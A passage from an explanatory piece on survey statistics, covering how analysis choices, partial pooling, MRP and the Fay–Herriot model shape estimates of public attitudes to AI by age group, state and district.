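The choice of age bands can create or erase a gap. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited, as were 51% of people aged 30 to 49, 47% of those aged 50 to 64 and 59% of those 65 and over. If these bands are combined into under-50s and people 50 and over, weighted by their rough shares of the population, the figure is about 53% for both groups. The same interviews can support headlines that age makes no difference, that the oldest are the most worried, or that under-30s worry more than people aged 50 to 64.

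The choice of comparison group matters as much. In Quinnipiac's March survey, Gen Z was well above average in expecting AI to reduce jobs. In Pew's June survey, the shares expecting job losses were 73%, 74%, 72% and 63%, from the youngest age group to the oldest. McClain and Park write that the young are as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses. In Pew's data, people aged 65 and over stand out instead, and most of them have retired.

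### People who are not sure

A low percentage can mean disagreement or uncertainty. In Pew's February survey, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups on harm to society shrinks from 13 points to about 8 when people who were not sure are left out. On how AI will affect people personally, it shrinks from 9 points (37% against 28%) to less than 3.

Leaving out unsure people can also change the order of groups:

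| Group | Expect harm to society | Not sure | Expect harm, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 48% | 8% | 52% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 21% | 44% |
| Men | 36% | 12% | 41% |
| Women | 43% | 15% | 51% |
| Lower income | 40% | 19% | 49% |
| Middle income | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| Upper income | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| Heard a lot about AI | 39% | 8% | 42% |
| Heard a little | 41% | 16% | 49% |
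| Heard nothing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The gender gap widens from 7 points to about 10. Lower-income adults move from slightly below middle-income adults to slightly above them, although a difference that small could be due to chance. People who have heard nothing about AI look the least worried in the first column and as worried as any other group in the last. The figure in the last column comes from about half of a group with an effective sample size of 97, so its margin of error is around 14 points.

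Excluding unsure respondents assumes that they would answer like the rest of their group. Nobody knows whether they would, but we can calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be for the age gap to disappear. If unsure under-30s split like other under-30s, about four in five unsure older people would have to expect harm. Fewer than half of the older people who gave a view expected harm. The gap in views is therefore probably real, but smaller than the published figures suggest.

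The published 35% is still the correct share of older people who expect harm. Being unsure about the next 20 years is also a reasonable position, and a report that leaves out people who are unsure makes older adults look more decided than they are.

### Excited and nervous at once

Combining positive and negative feelings into one score hides how common each feeling is. In the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely of any age group to say that AI makes them nervous (52% on average across 32 countries) and also the most likely to say that it makes them excited (56%). Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share gives +4. A group in which 24% were excited and 20% nervous would get the same score, even though both feelings are much less common in that group.

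At least 8% of under-35s must have agreed with both statements. The true overlap is probably much larger, since Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the same people often feel both emotions. For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day and fears for an entry-level job could agree with both statements.

Careless answers could also explain the finding. The Monitor is an online survey, and careless respondents who agree with everything tend to claim to be young. If 10% of supposed under-35s agreed with every statement, they would raise both figures by about 5 points. But Pew's randomly recruited panel gives the finding some support. In June, 11% of under-30s were more excited than concerned, against 4% of people 65 and over, and a majority of each group were more concerned than excited.

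### Types of attitude

Age gaps are also a poor guide to any one person's views. With Pew's four age groups weighted by their approximate shares of the population, age accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether Americans expect AI to harm society. Even among under-30s, the most worried group, fewer than half expect harm. The gap can still matter to a government. The United States has more than 50 million adults under 30, so the 10-point gap between them and older adults amounts to about 5 million people.

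An alternative is to group people by their answers and only then look at who they are. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did this with 5,255 Americans whom Pew had surveyed in August 2024. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden types and that each type has its own probability of giving each answer. A computer then searches for the types that make the actual answers most likely. Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were about a specific risk, such as impersonation or job loss. Four types emerged:

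| Type | Share of adults | Typical answers on the six risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Spread out, with about half little or not at all concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned |

Ten traits, including age, gender, education, party, income and race, were weak predictors of a person's type. The pseudo-R², which measures how much the traits improve on guessing from the overall shares, was 0.025, where zero means no improvement. Gender was the strongest predictor of belonging to the least worried type, but the published odds imply that roughly 14% of men and 7% of women belong to it, so the large majority of both sexes belong to other types. People aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least or the most worried type, a pattern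 that an average would hide. Analysing Republicans and Democrats separately produced nearly the same four types.

Rafe and colleagues conclude that these are distinct kinds of people, not points on one scale from calm to worried, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Three of the types differ mainly in whether their members say "somewhat", "very" or "extremely", which looks a lot like one scale, and some people choose the strongest answer to any question. The model also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a type, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions broke that assumption. The number of types is partly a judgement, since the main statistical criterion kept improving up to seven, the most they tried. They chose four because the gains had slowed and a fifth type would have contained only 1.5% of people.

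The finding that demographics predict little doesn't depend on there being exactly four types, and Lundgren and Tallberg's results fit it. In their seven countries, perceived risk predicted whether people put safety before innovation, but left-right ideology didn't. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because thinking that AI is risky and wanting safety first are nearly the same opinion.

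The types may also have changed since August 2024. At that time, under-30s were no more likely than people aged 30 to 49 to be in the most worried type. Over the next two years, however, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points among under-30s and by 4 points among people aged 30 to 49.

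## Estimating small groups with a model

If a pollster has interviewed only 20 people in a group, their answers give a very noisy estimate of what the whole group thinks. The national figure rests on thousands of interviews, but hardly any were with members of the group. The pollster can publish either figure, or a weighted average of the two that gives more weight to the more reliable one. Statisticians call this averaging partial pooling, and most methods for estimating small groups are based on it.

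### Partial pooling

Suppose that 50% of all adults expect AI to do harm, compared with 65% of the respondents in one group. The partially pooled estimate is

estimate = w × group figure + (1 − w) × national figure

w = n / (n + k), where k = p × (1 − p) / s²

Here n is the number of interviews in the group, or the effective sample size if the survey weights vary, p is the national share, and s is the typical distance between a group's true figure and the national one. The formula weights the group's own figure and the national figure by how precise each is as an estimate for the group. The squared standard error of the group's own figure is p × (1 − p) / n, and the squared error of the national figure averages s².

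If groups typically differ from the national figure by 5 points, k is 0.25 / 0.0025, or 100. The national figure then counts as much as 100 interviews with the group. With 20 interviews, w is 20/120, so the estimate keeps only a sixth of the 15-point gap and comes to 52.5%. With 400 interviews, w is 400/500 and the estimate is 62%.

The last three columns below give the typical error (the root mean square) of each approach across many groups:

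| Interviews in the group | Pooled estimate | Error, group figure alone (points) | Error, national figure alone | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.5% | 11.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 57.5% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 62% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Pooling helps most in the middle row, where the two figures are equally reliable. With 20 interviews, it is barely better than assuming that the group thinks like everyone else. Pooling also narrows the interval, from 44–86% for the 20 interviews alone to 44–61%.

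A pollster can estimate s from the survey itself. Suppose that a survey has many groups of 100 people each. Sampling error alone would give their results a standard deviation of 5 points. If the actual standard deviation is 7 points, the real differences between groups have a standard deviation of √(7² − 5²), or about 4.9 points. This method works well with 50 states but badly with four ethnic groups, because four results are too few to give a reliable estimate of the spread. The choice of s also has a large effect when a group has few interviews. For the group of 20, the estimate would be 50.5% if s were 2 points and 56.7% if it were 10.

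The same arithmetic applies to the AI Policy Institute's Hispanic respondents, whose effective sample size was about 30. If groups typically differ by 5 points, the estimate of Hispanic respondents' support for safety testing falls from 63% to 60%, compared with 59% among all respondents.

Partial pooling lowers the average error but makes estimates worse for groups that really are unusual. If the true figure for the group of 20 is 65%, the pooled estimate will be about 12 points too low on average. The usual remedy is to pull the figure towards a better target than the national average. For young women without a degree, a good target is an estimate based on the survey's results for young people, women and people without degrees.

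### The regression

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) builds that target from a regression and then averages the results over the population. Marbach (*Bounding MrP*, 2026) calls it the dominant method for estimating opinion in places such as US states and British constituencies. The online tutorial *Introduction to MRP* applies it to answers from 5,000 Americans on whether employers should be able to decline to cover abortions in their insurance plans.

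The method starts by dividing the population into cells. The tutorial crosses 50 states, six age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups and five levels of education, which makes 12,000 cells. With 5,000 respondents, at least 7,000 cells are empty, so it is impossible to estimate every cell directly.

A multilevel logistic regression fills the gaps. It gives each person a score and converts the score into a probability:

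probability of "yes" = logit⁻¹(baseline + sex + age + education + ethnicity + state)

The function logit⁻¹(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps every result between 0% and 100%. A score of zero gives 50%, and near there, adding 0.1 to the score adds about 2.5 percentage points. The tutorial's model also has terms for combinations of traits, such as age with education, because the effect of a degree may differ between young and old people.

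The word "multilevel" refers to how the model treats the terms within each trait. An ordinary regression estimates six separate numbers for the six age bands. A multilevel regression assumes that the six numbers come from one distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data:

age terms ~ Normal(0, σ²)

This produces partial pooling. Kastellec, Lax and Phillips (2019), in *Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R*, explain that the pull towards the average is stronger when σ is small and when a group has fewer respondents. Their example is a sample with ten Hispanic respondents who all answer "no". An ordinary regression would estimate that no Hispanic person in the country says "yes", which is as absurd as a margin of error of zero for a result of 0%. The multilevel regression gives Hispanic people a lower estimate than average, but a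 believable one. The tutorial gives sex an ordinary coefficient instead, because two categories are too few to estimate a spread.

Published formulas and fitted models don't always match. The tutorial's formula has a term for age, but the code for its main example omits it, so age affects the estimates only in combination with education. Readers can discover this only because the code is public.

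### Predictors for places

States need extra help, because a national survey may include hundreds of people from California and nobody from Wyoming. The model therefore gives each state a predicted term based on facts about the state itself:

state term ~ Normal(region + b × Republican vote share, σ²)

The prediction requires no extra interviews because vote shares are public. A state with no respondents gets the predicted term. If a state has many respondents and their answers differ from the prediction, its term moves away from the predicted value.

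How far a state's estimate can move from the model's prediction depends on σ. Kastellec and colleagues fitted their model to 6,341 answers about same-sex marriage from five national polls in 2004, with region, religion and the presidential vote as predictors. With those predictors included, σ for states was 0.04, or about 1 percentage point. At that value, a state would need at least 2,500 interviews before its own answers counted as much as the prediction. The average state had about 130, so its answers made up about 5% of its state term. The resulting state estimates mostly reflected demographic makeup, region, religion and voting.

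This is a sensible estimate when the predictors are good, but it limits how the results can be used. If a model uses Republican vote share to estimate opinion on AI regulation in each state, and a researcher then finds that opinion follows the vote, that finding partly reflects the model's own assumption.

### The population table and the average

The regression gives a predicted percentage for every cell, including the empty ones. Poststratification then averages the cells in proportion to the number of people in each. For a state or any other group g,

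estimate for g = Σ Nⱼθⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

where θⱼ is the predicted percentage in cell j, Nⱼ is the number of people in that cell, and both sums run over the cells in g. The counts come from a census or a very large official survey. In the tutorial's table, one row records 23,948 white men in Alabama who are aged 18 to 29 and did not finish high school.

The population counts used in poststratification include people who have no opinion. If an analyst drops the fifth of older Americans in Pew's survey who were not sure how AI would affect society, and then poststratifies, the estimate counts all older adults as if they held an opinion. Kastellec and colleagues advise running the model once for "yes" and once for "no", each as a share of all respondents. The share among people with an opinion is then the "yes" estimate divided by the sum of the two.

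Most analysts fit the model with Bayesian software, which produces many plausible sets of values for the model's terms instead of one best set. The tutorial uses 1,000 sets. For each one, the computer recalculates the estimates for all 12,000 cells and their weighted averages, which gives 1,000 estimates for the country and 1,000 for each state. The middle 95% of the estimates for the country or a state form its uncertainty interval.

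### A miniature example

Suppose that a national survey asks whether AI will do harm, and that two of the states in it have these invented results:

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state, expect harm | 52 of 180 (29%) | 88 of 220 (40%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Small state, expect harm | 6 of 14 (43%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The model uses the whole survey to estimate a score of −0.70 for graduates and −0.20 for non-graduates. It also estimates a standard deviation (σ) of 0.2 between states, or about 5 points, which is close to the tutorial's value.

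1. The small state's respondents expect harm more often than their education predicts. Taken at face value, their answers imply a state term of about 0.76. With only 20 interviews, partial pooling reduces it to 0.12.
2. The large state's answers imply a term of −0.20. With 400 interviews, pooling changes it only to −0.16.
3. Adding the terms gives a score for each cell. A non-graduate in the small state has −0.20 + 0.12 = −0.08, and logit⁻¹(−0.08) is 48%. The other cells are 36% for graduates in the small state, and 30% and 41% for graduates and non-graduates in the large one.
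4. Census counts show that a quarter of adults in the small state have a degree, so its estimate is 0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 48%, or 45%. In the large state 40% have a degree, and the estimate is 37%.

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted respondents | 35% | 55% |
| Weighted on education, no model | 36% | 73% |
| MRP estimate | 37% | 45% |
| MRP margin of error (points) | ±4 | ±9 |

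Weighting without a model makes the small state's figure much worse. Graduates are 70% of its sample and 25% of its population, so the correction puts three quarters of the weight on six people, five of whom expect harm. MRP makes the same correction but relies on the education gap in the whole survey. If the small state had supplied no interviews at all, its estimate would have been 42%, so its 20 respondents moved it by 3 points. (The margins treat the education scores and σ as known, so a full calculation would give slightly wider ones.)

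The same four cells can produce estimates for other groups. Combining the non-graduates of both states gives 42%, and combining the graduates gives 30%. MRP therefore suits crosstabs as well as maps. In survey statistics, a "small area" need not be a place. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023), a review, defines small areas to include demographic subgroups with few or no respondents.

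### When the population table is incomplete

MRP needs the full cross-table, which shows how many people have each combination of traits. Marbach points out that privacy rules usually limit a census table for a small area to a few variables at a time. An analyst may know how many graduates and how many under-30s live in a district, but not how many of the graduates are under 30. Marbach also notes that most censuses don't record strong predictors of opinion such as party.

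Some analysts leave out the variables that are missing from the population table. Others assume that the traits are unrelated and multiply their shares, or take the relationship between them from a national survey and rake it to match the local totals. Still others model the missing trait, for example by predicting party from age, sex and education. Every method but the first adds an assumption about how many people have each combination of traits, which nobody has counted. According to Marbach, political scientists in practice ignore the uncertainty this adds, so their published intervals are too narrow.

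Marbach's alternative is to calculate the lowest and highest estimates that any cross-table could produce while still matching the known totals. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value under fixed constraints, does this quickly. The invented survey used earlier to explain raking shows how it works. Of every 1,000 adults, 200 were under 30 and 350 were graduates. If those totals were all that the analyst knew, anything from zero to 200 people could be young graduates. With the opinions from that example, the results are:

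| Young graduates per 1,000 adults | All adults who expect harm | Under-30s who expect harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest possible) | 39.5% | 55% |
| 50 (the true number) | 39.0% | 50% |
| 70 (if age and education were unrelated) | 38.8% | 48% |
| 200 (highest possible) | 37.5% | 35% |

The missing table hardly changes the overall figure, because each extra young graduate means one fewer older graduate, but it could change the figure for the under-30s by 20 points. Most work on MRP concerns totals for places, where the missing counts often make little difference. An analyst who uses MRP for demographic groups within a place can't assume the same.

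Even a complete table may contain error, because in the United States it usually comes from the American Community Survey, which is itself a sample. The tutorial explicitly ignores this uncertainty for simplicity.

### Where the methods came from

Poststratification was already a standard correction when Gelman and Little (1997) combined it with regression in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*. On its own, poststratification needs enough interviews in every cell, which limits how finely a pollster can divide the population. Gelman and Little estimated the cell averages with a multilevel model, which allowed many more cells, and applied the method to US pre-election polls divided by state.

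Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, used the method on polls from the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections and compared the estimates with the state results. They expected its main use to be estimating state opinion on issues, where no official result exists.

Before that, researchers who wanted state opinion mostly merged national polls until each state had enough respondents. Kastellec and colleagues note that this often took ten or more years of surveys. The approach would work poorly for attitudes to AI, because the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited rose by 24 points in five years.

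*Multivariate MRP* (2025) argues that even with a survey as big as the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed almost 60,000 people in 2018, researchers need a model to make state estimates when they look at two or three questions together. An example would be estimating the share of people in Ohio who both expect AI to cut jobs and oppose regulating it.

### The Fay–Herriot model

MRP requires each respondent's answers, which pollsters often don't release. The Fay–Herriot model, published in 1979, requires only an estimate for each group and its margin of error. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot developed it to improve income estimates from the 1970 US census for places with fewer than 1,000 residents. The Census Bureau then used the results in a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments.

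The model has two parts. The published figure for a group equals the true figure plus sampling error with a known variance D. The true figure equals a prediction from facts about the group plus a real deviation with variance A. The best estimate is then

estimate = A / (A + D) × published figure + D / (A + D) × predicted figure

If the prediction is just the national average, this is the partial pooling formula from the start of this section. The method improves on that formula because the prediction can use any public information about the group.

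Polls about AI offer plenty of material for it. In October 2025, Roy Morgan, an Australian polling firm, surveyed 3,543 adults by text message and found that 65% thought AI created more problems than it solved. Its weighted results for states ranged from 63% in New South Wales to 73% in South Australia. If the interviews were spread in proportion to population and the weights were equal, Tasmania's 71% came from about 75 people and had a margin of ±10 points. The last two columns apply the formula with the national 65% as the prediction, under two assumptions about how much states really differ:

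| State | Interviews (assumed) | Published | Estimate if states differ by 3 points | Estimate if states differ by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | 240 | 73% | 69% | 71% |
| Tasmania | 75 | 71% | 66% | 68% |
| Victoria | 920 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| New South Wales | 1,100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Tasmania is 8 points above New South Wales in the published figures and 3 to 5 points above it after pooling. South Australia remains the most sceptical state under both assumptions, because its result is further from the average and is based on more interviews.

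Adding a predictor, such as whether people live in regional or urban areas, could improve the model. Roy Morgan found more scepticism in regional areas (69%) than in urban ones (63%). If three in five Tasmanians live in regional areas, the prediction for Tasmania rises from 65% to about 67%, and the estimate under the 3-point assumption rises from 66% to 68%.

MRP is usually the better choice when individual answers are available, because it also corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people in each state. The Fay–Herriot model assumes each published figure is unbiased and corrects only its sampling error. But an outsider with a spreadsheet can apply it to a crosstab if the pollster publishes a margin of error or an effective sample size for every row.

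### AI surveys that used a model

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about AI risk through Prolific. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. They also estimated that 70% supported a federal regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration. About 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

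According to Rethink Priorities' method appendix, 2,444 of the 2,523 people sampled consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. The MRP model included age, sex, race, household income, education, party and state, with each state's 2020 Republican vote share as an area-level predictor. The US census doesn't record party, so the party counts in the population table must have come from another source.

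Rethink Priorities also compared the MRP results with estimates from ordinary weighting that included how often people use the internet, a trait MRP couldn't use because the population table lacked it. The two sets of estimates were nearly the same, which is good evidence that the choice of adjustment didn't matter much for the national figures. But both sets come from the same volunteers, so a difference between Prolific members and other people of the same age, education and party would affect both equally.

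One result suggests such a difference is possible. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% more harm than good. A Monmouth University poll two months earlier had found 9% expecting more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts of each. Elsey and Moss suggest that the wording explains part of the gap, since Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves. The answer options also differed. People who take online surveys for money may also be keener on technology than people who don't, and in Rethink Priorities' own data, people who used the internet less tended to be more concerned about AI. MRP can't separate these explanations, because it estimates how the whole population would answer a question if everyone resembled the respondents in their cell.

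Opposition to a pause was about 1.5 times as common among men as among women, but support exceeded opposition in every group that Elsey and Moss examined. Partial pooling makes the second finding slightly more likely, because it pulls each group's estimate towards the national result, in which support led by 26 points. A small group that opposed a pause could therefore appear mildly in favour.

Rethink Priorities returned to the subject in Pulse, a repeated survey of US adults. It interviewed about 5,600 people for the wave of February to April 2025. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, poststratified the results by age, sex, income, race, education, state, region and party, but don't name the regression that produced the cell estimates. In 2025, 19% of adults did not worry about AI at all and 37% worried only a little. The share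 who worried a fair amount rose from 27% in 2024 to 29%.

The probability of superiority measures change as the chance that a randomly chosen adult from one survey reports more worry than one from the other, usually with ties split evenly. A value of 0.5 means no change. The value was 0.59 for the comparison with April 2023 and 0.51 (interval 0.50 to 0.52) for the comparison with summer 2024. Worry rose clearly over two years but hardly at all over the last few months.

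The write-up contradicts itself on race. Its summary lists White adults among the groups with higher worry, but its main text reports higher worry among non-white respondents and describes the result for Asian Americans as somewhat surprising. The main text seems more likely to be right, since it discusses the result in detail. Asian Americans and 18- to 24-year-olds were the only groups that leaned towards speeding up AI development. Worry and enthusiasm can go together, as they did among young people in the Ipsos AI Monitor. But only 2,818 people saw the question on speeding up development, and about 170 of them were Asian American if the sample mirrored the country. Their estimate depends noticeably on how strongly the model pooled ethnic groups, which the write-up does not report.

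The Survey Assessing Risks from AI, by the University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research, used MRP in Australia. It sampled 1,141 adults from a commercial online panel in January and February 2024, with quotas for gender, age and state. The model used sex, age, state or territory and education, with counts from the 2021 census. About nine in ten Australians supported a new regulatory body for AI, and about a third thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

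This model used fewer traits than the American one, leaving out income and political preference, and the description mentions no area-level predictors. That matters little for the national figures but would matter for the smaller places. If the quotas followed population, the survey included about 11 people from the Northern Territory. With states differing by 5 points, those 11 interviews would count for about a tenth of the territory's estimate. Without area-level predictors, the rest would come from the territory's demographic mix and the national average.

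In a second round, the team surveyed 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, and that 80% would accept a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The article gives no estimation method, so these figures may not be MRP estimates like those of 2024.

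### State opinion on AI

All of these surveys used a model mainly to make an online sample resemble the country. The method was originally meant to estimate opinion state by state, which would also be useful for studying attitudes to AI because US states now pass their own AI laws.

The alternative is to survey a state directly, as Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) did for Carnegie California in what they call the broadest statewide survey on AI to date. Doing this in every state would be expensive. A margin of error of ±5 points in each of the 50 states takes about 19,000 interviews with equal weights, or 27,000 with a design effect of 1.4. Kastellec and colleagues say that a single national poll of about 1,400 people can be enough for reasonable estimates with MRP, though their evidence comes from issues such as gay rights, on which age, education and religion strongly predict opinion.

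Attitudes to AI are harder to estimate this way, because demographic traits predict them only weakly. The parties differed by 6 points on harm to society in Pew's February survey, so moving 20% of a state's adults from one party to the other would change the state's estimate by about 1 point. Middle-income and upper-income adults differed by 9 points, so moving 10% of adults between those groups would also change it by about 1 point. A model with predictors like these will give every state nearly the same figure.

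If a model gives similar estimates for different states, the states may really be alike, or the model may lack whatever makes them different. Suppose that a large employer in a small state has just replaced much of its staff with AI, and concern there has jumped by 15 points. The usual predictors would not capture the jump. The answers of the state's respondents would reflect it, but a national poll might include only a dozen of them, and partial pooling would treat most of the difference as chance.

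## How accurate model-based estimates are

Researchers can measure how accurate a model's estimates are only where they know the true answer. They get that answer mainly from surveys so large that each state's own respondents give a good figure, or from official counts, such as referendum results.

### Tests in states and districts

In 2009 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared MRP with disaggregation, which takes the plain percentage among each state's own respondents. They tested both methods on opinion about same-sex marriage and on presidential voting. In very large samples the two methods were about equally accurate. As the samples shrank to the size of an ordinary national poll, disaggregation became much less accurate, while the accuracy of MRP hardly changed.

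Warshaw and Rodden's *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?* (2010), a working version of an article published in 2012, extended the test to electoral districts and six issues. They merged three surveys with more than 100,000 respondents in total. For each issue, they used about three quarters of the answers to define the "true" opinion in each district, and drew smaller samples from the rest 500 times. On same-sex marriage, MRP with a national sample of 2,500 had a lower average error than disaggregation with 30,000.

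They also compared estimates of opposition to same-sex marriage with the results of referendums on it in five states. In state senate districts, the average error was 6.6 points for MRP and 10.2 for disaggregation. In congressional districts, which have more respondents each, it was 5.6 points for MRP and 6.8 for disaggregation. Part of the error arises because the survey covered all adults, not just those who voted.

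Those results suggested that MRP was dependable, but they covered only a few questions. In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, Buttice and Highton (2013) tested MRP on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 people. For each question, they treated all the respondents as the population, drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, and estimated opinion in every state from each sample.

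The average correlation between the estimates and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. If state opinions and estimates follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means that the estimates put two randomly chosen states in the right order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a correlation of 0.09, they do so 53% of the time.

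### Why some questions work and others don't

Buttice and Highton traced most of the variation in accuracy to two things. The first is how well the state-level predictors, here the presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, track true opinion across states. They measured this with R², the share of the variation between states that the predictors explain. The second is how much true opinion differs between states, which they measured with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in opinion that lies between states. How well age, sex, race and education predicted a person's answer made little difference.

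MRP did best on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, which include the kind of issue that the earlier tests had relied on:

| Questions | Correlation with true opinion | R² of state predictors | Intraclass correlation | Typical difference between states (points) | Square root of R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 on abortion, gay rights and stem cells | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.024 | 7.7 | 0.79 |
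| 76 others | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.009 | 4.7 | 0.56 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The typical difference is a standard deviation and assumes that national opinion splits evenly. The square root of R² is the correlation that the state predictors would achieve without any interviews in the state, and it nearly matches MRP's correlation. A sample of 1,500 averages about 30 people per state, too few to move an estimate far from what the predictors imply, so MRP is about as accurate as its predictors alone.

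Warshaw and Rodden found something similar for districts. A model that used only facts about places, such as average income and the state's share of evangelicals, did almost as well on most issues as the full model, which also used individual traits.

Lax and Phillips replied in a letter published on Gelman's blog as *Mister P* (2013). They welcomed the wider tests and said they had stressed the need for a good model since 2009. Buttice and Highton answered in *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification*, asking how much confidence a researcher with a single national sample of 1,500 should have in the estimates. Calculating the R² in the table requires knowing true opinion in every state, which is what MRP is used to estimate. Researchers therefore have to judge from similar questions whether the predictors are good enough.

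### Predicting local opinion on AI

Surveys that interview enough people in each place suggest that opinion on AI varies little between places. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports on surveys in 11 battleground states and 28 congressional districts, with at least 600 interviews in each state and 400 in each district. Support for an international treaty against AI weapons that fire without a human command ranged from 69% to 84% across these 39 places, a spread of 15 points. The margins of error ran from ±2.9 to ±7.6 points. If they were typically about ±5.5, chance alone would produce a spread of about 12 points, and the real differences would have a standard deviation of less than 3 points. Battleground places are politically similar, so opinion may vary more across the whole country.

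Models usually use a state's past votes to help predict its opinion, and how much this helps depends on how far apart the parties are on the issue. The table below assumes that the Republican share of adults typically varies by 10 points between states, and that true opinion varies by 3 points. The party figures come from Pew's February survey, except those on data centres, which come from a CNBC poll of voters reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

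| View | Democrats | Republicans | State differences due to party (points) | Correlation of past vote with state opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will harm society | 43% | 37% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Would support a data centre near home | 4% | 24% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

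A state's vote would be a poor guide to whether its people expect harm from AI and a fair guide to whether they would accept a data centre. It could be a better guide if people in Republican states differ from people of the same party elsewhere, or a worse one if other differences between states offset the party pattern.

The relationship between party and attitudes can also change quickly. In 2024, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with about 54% of Democrats. By 2026, Democrats had become the less confident party. A researcher who merged the two surveys to get more interviews and fitted one vote effect to both would find almost no relationship, although there was a strong one in each year. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that attitudes to data centres became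 more polarised by party within six months.

Direct evidence on states also gives little support for using past votes as a predictor. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that views on regulating AI don't follow the usual divide between Republican and Democratic states. Missouri and Washington were the most worried about too little oversight, and New York and Tennessee about government overreach. The survey, described in Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025), had nearly 21,000 respondents, or about 420 per state. That gives a margin of error of at least ±4.8 points, so chance may partly explain which states ranked highest and lowest.

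Researchers could look for predictors more closely related to AI. Brookings, a US think tank, has compared how exposed each county's jobs are to AI with how the county voted in 2024. Exposure is highest in big cities with many office workers, so it might help predict concern about jobs. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use in every US county from Microsoft's usage data. But its model borrows information from neighbouring counties, so a researcher who used the estimates as a predictor would also rely on that model's assumptions.

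### Maps that look too smooth

Estimates from a model vary less than true opinion does, even when the model is right. Suppose true opinion varies between 50 states with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a poll interviews 30 people in each. Without useful predictors, partial pooling keeps about a tenth of the difference between each state's poll result and the average. The true figures would span about 13 points from the lowest state to the highest, and the estimates about 4.

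That much pooling gives the smallest average error. Over-smoothing is pooling beyond this point, which happens easily because σ, the spread between states, is hard to estimate. In the same poll, sampling error alone would give the state results a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Real differences of 3 points would raise it only to 9.6, and with 50 states the estimate of that standard deviation is uncertain by about 1 point. A model fitted to these data could easily put σ near zero and give similar populations identical figures.

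Over-smoothing also makes the intervals too narrow, because the model treats interviews from elsewhere as information about the place. *Restricted Multivariate Spatial Modeling* (2026) found this in US maps of small counts by race and sex. For Black Americans, one model drew a smooth gradient between the West Coast and the Midwest, across areas where few Black people live and there was too little data to counter the smoothing. Such a model can produce an estimate that counts as reliable even where the observed count is zero.

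Smoothing can hide differences between places on a map, and the model's predictors can add differences that don't exist. Even if opinion were unrelated to how states vote, a sample of 1,500 would typically produce a small estimated effect of state vote by chance. That effect would be enough to put a gap of 2 or 3 points between a state 10 points more Republican than average and one 10 points less, and the map would look like an election map. Proving that two states differ requires interviews in those states.

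*Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) describes two checks for over-smoothing. One plots the model's estimates against the direct ones to see whether the model has flattened them. The other compares the model's estimates for small areas with those of a coarser model that assumes all small areas within a region are identical. If the detailed model's estimates vary much less than the coarser model's, it has probably smoothed too much.

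### Errors that these tests miss

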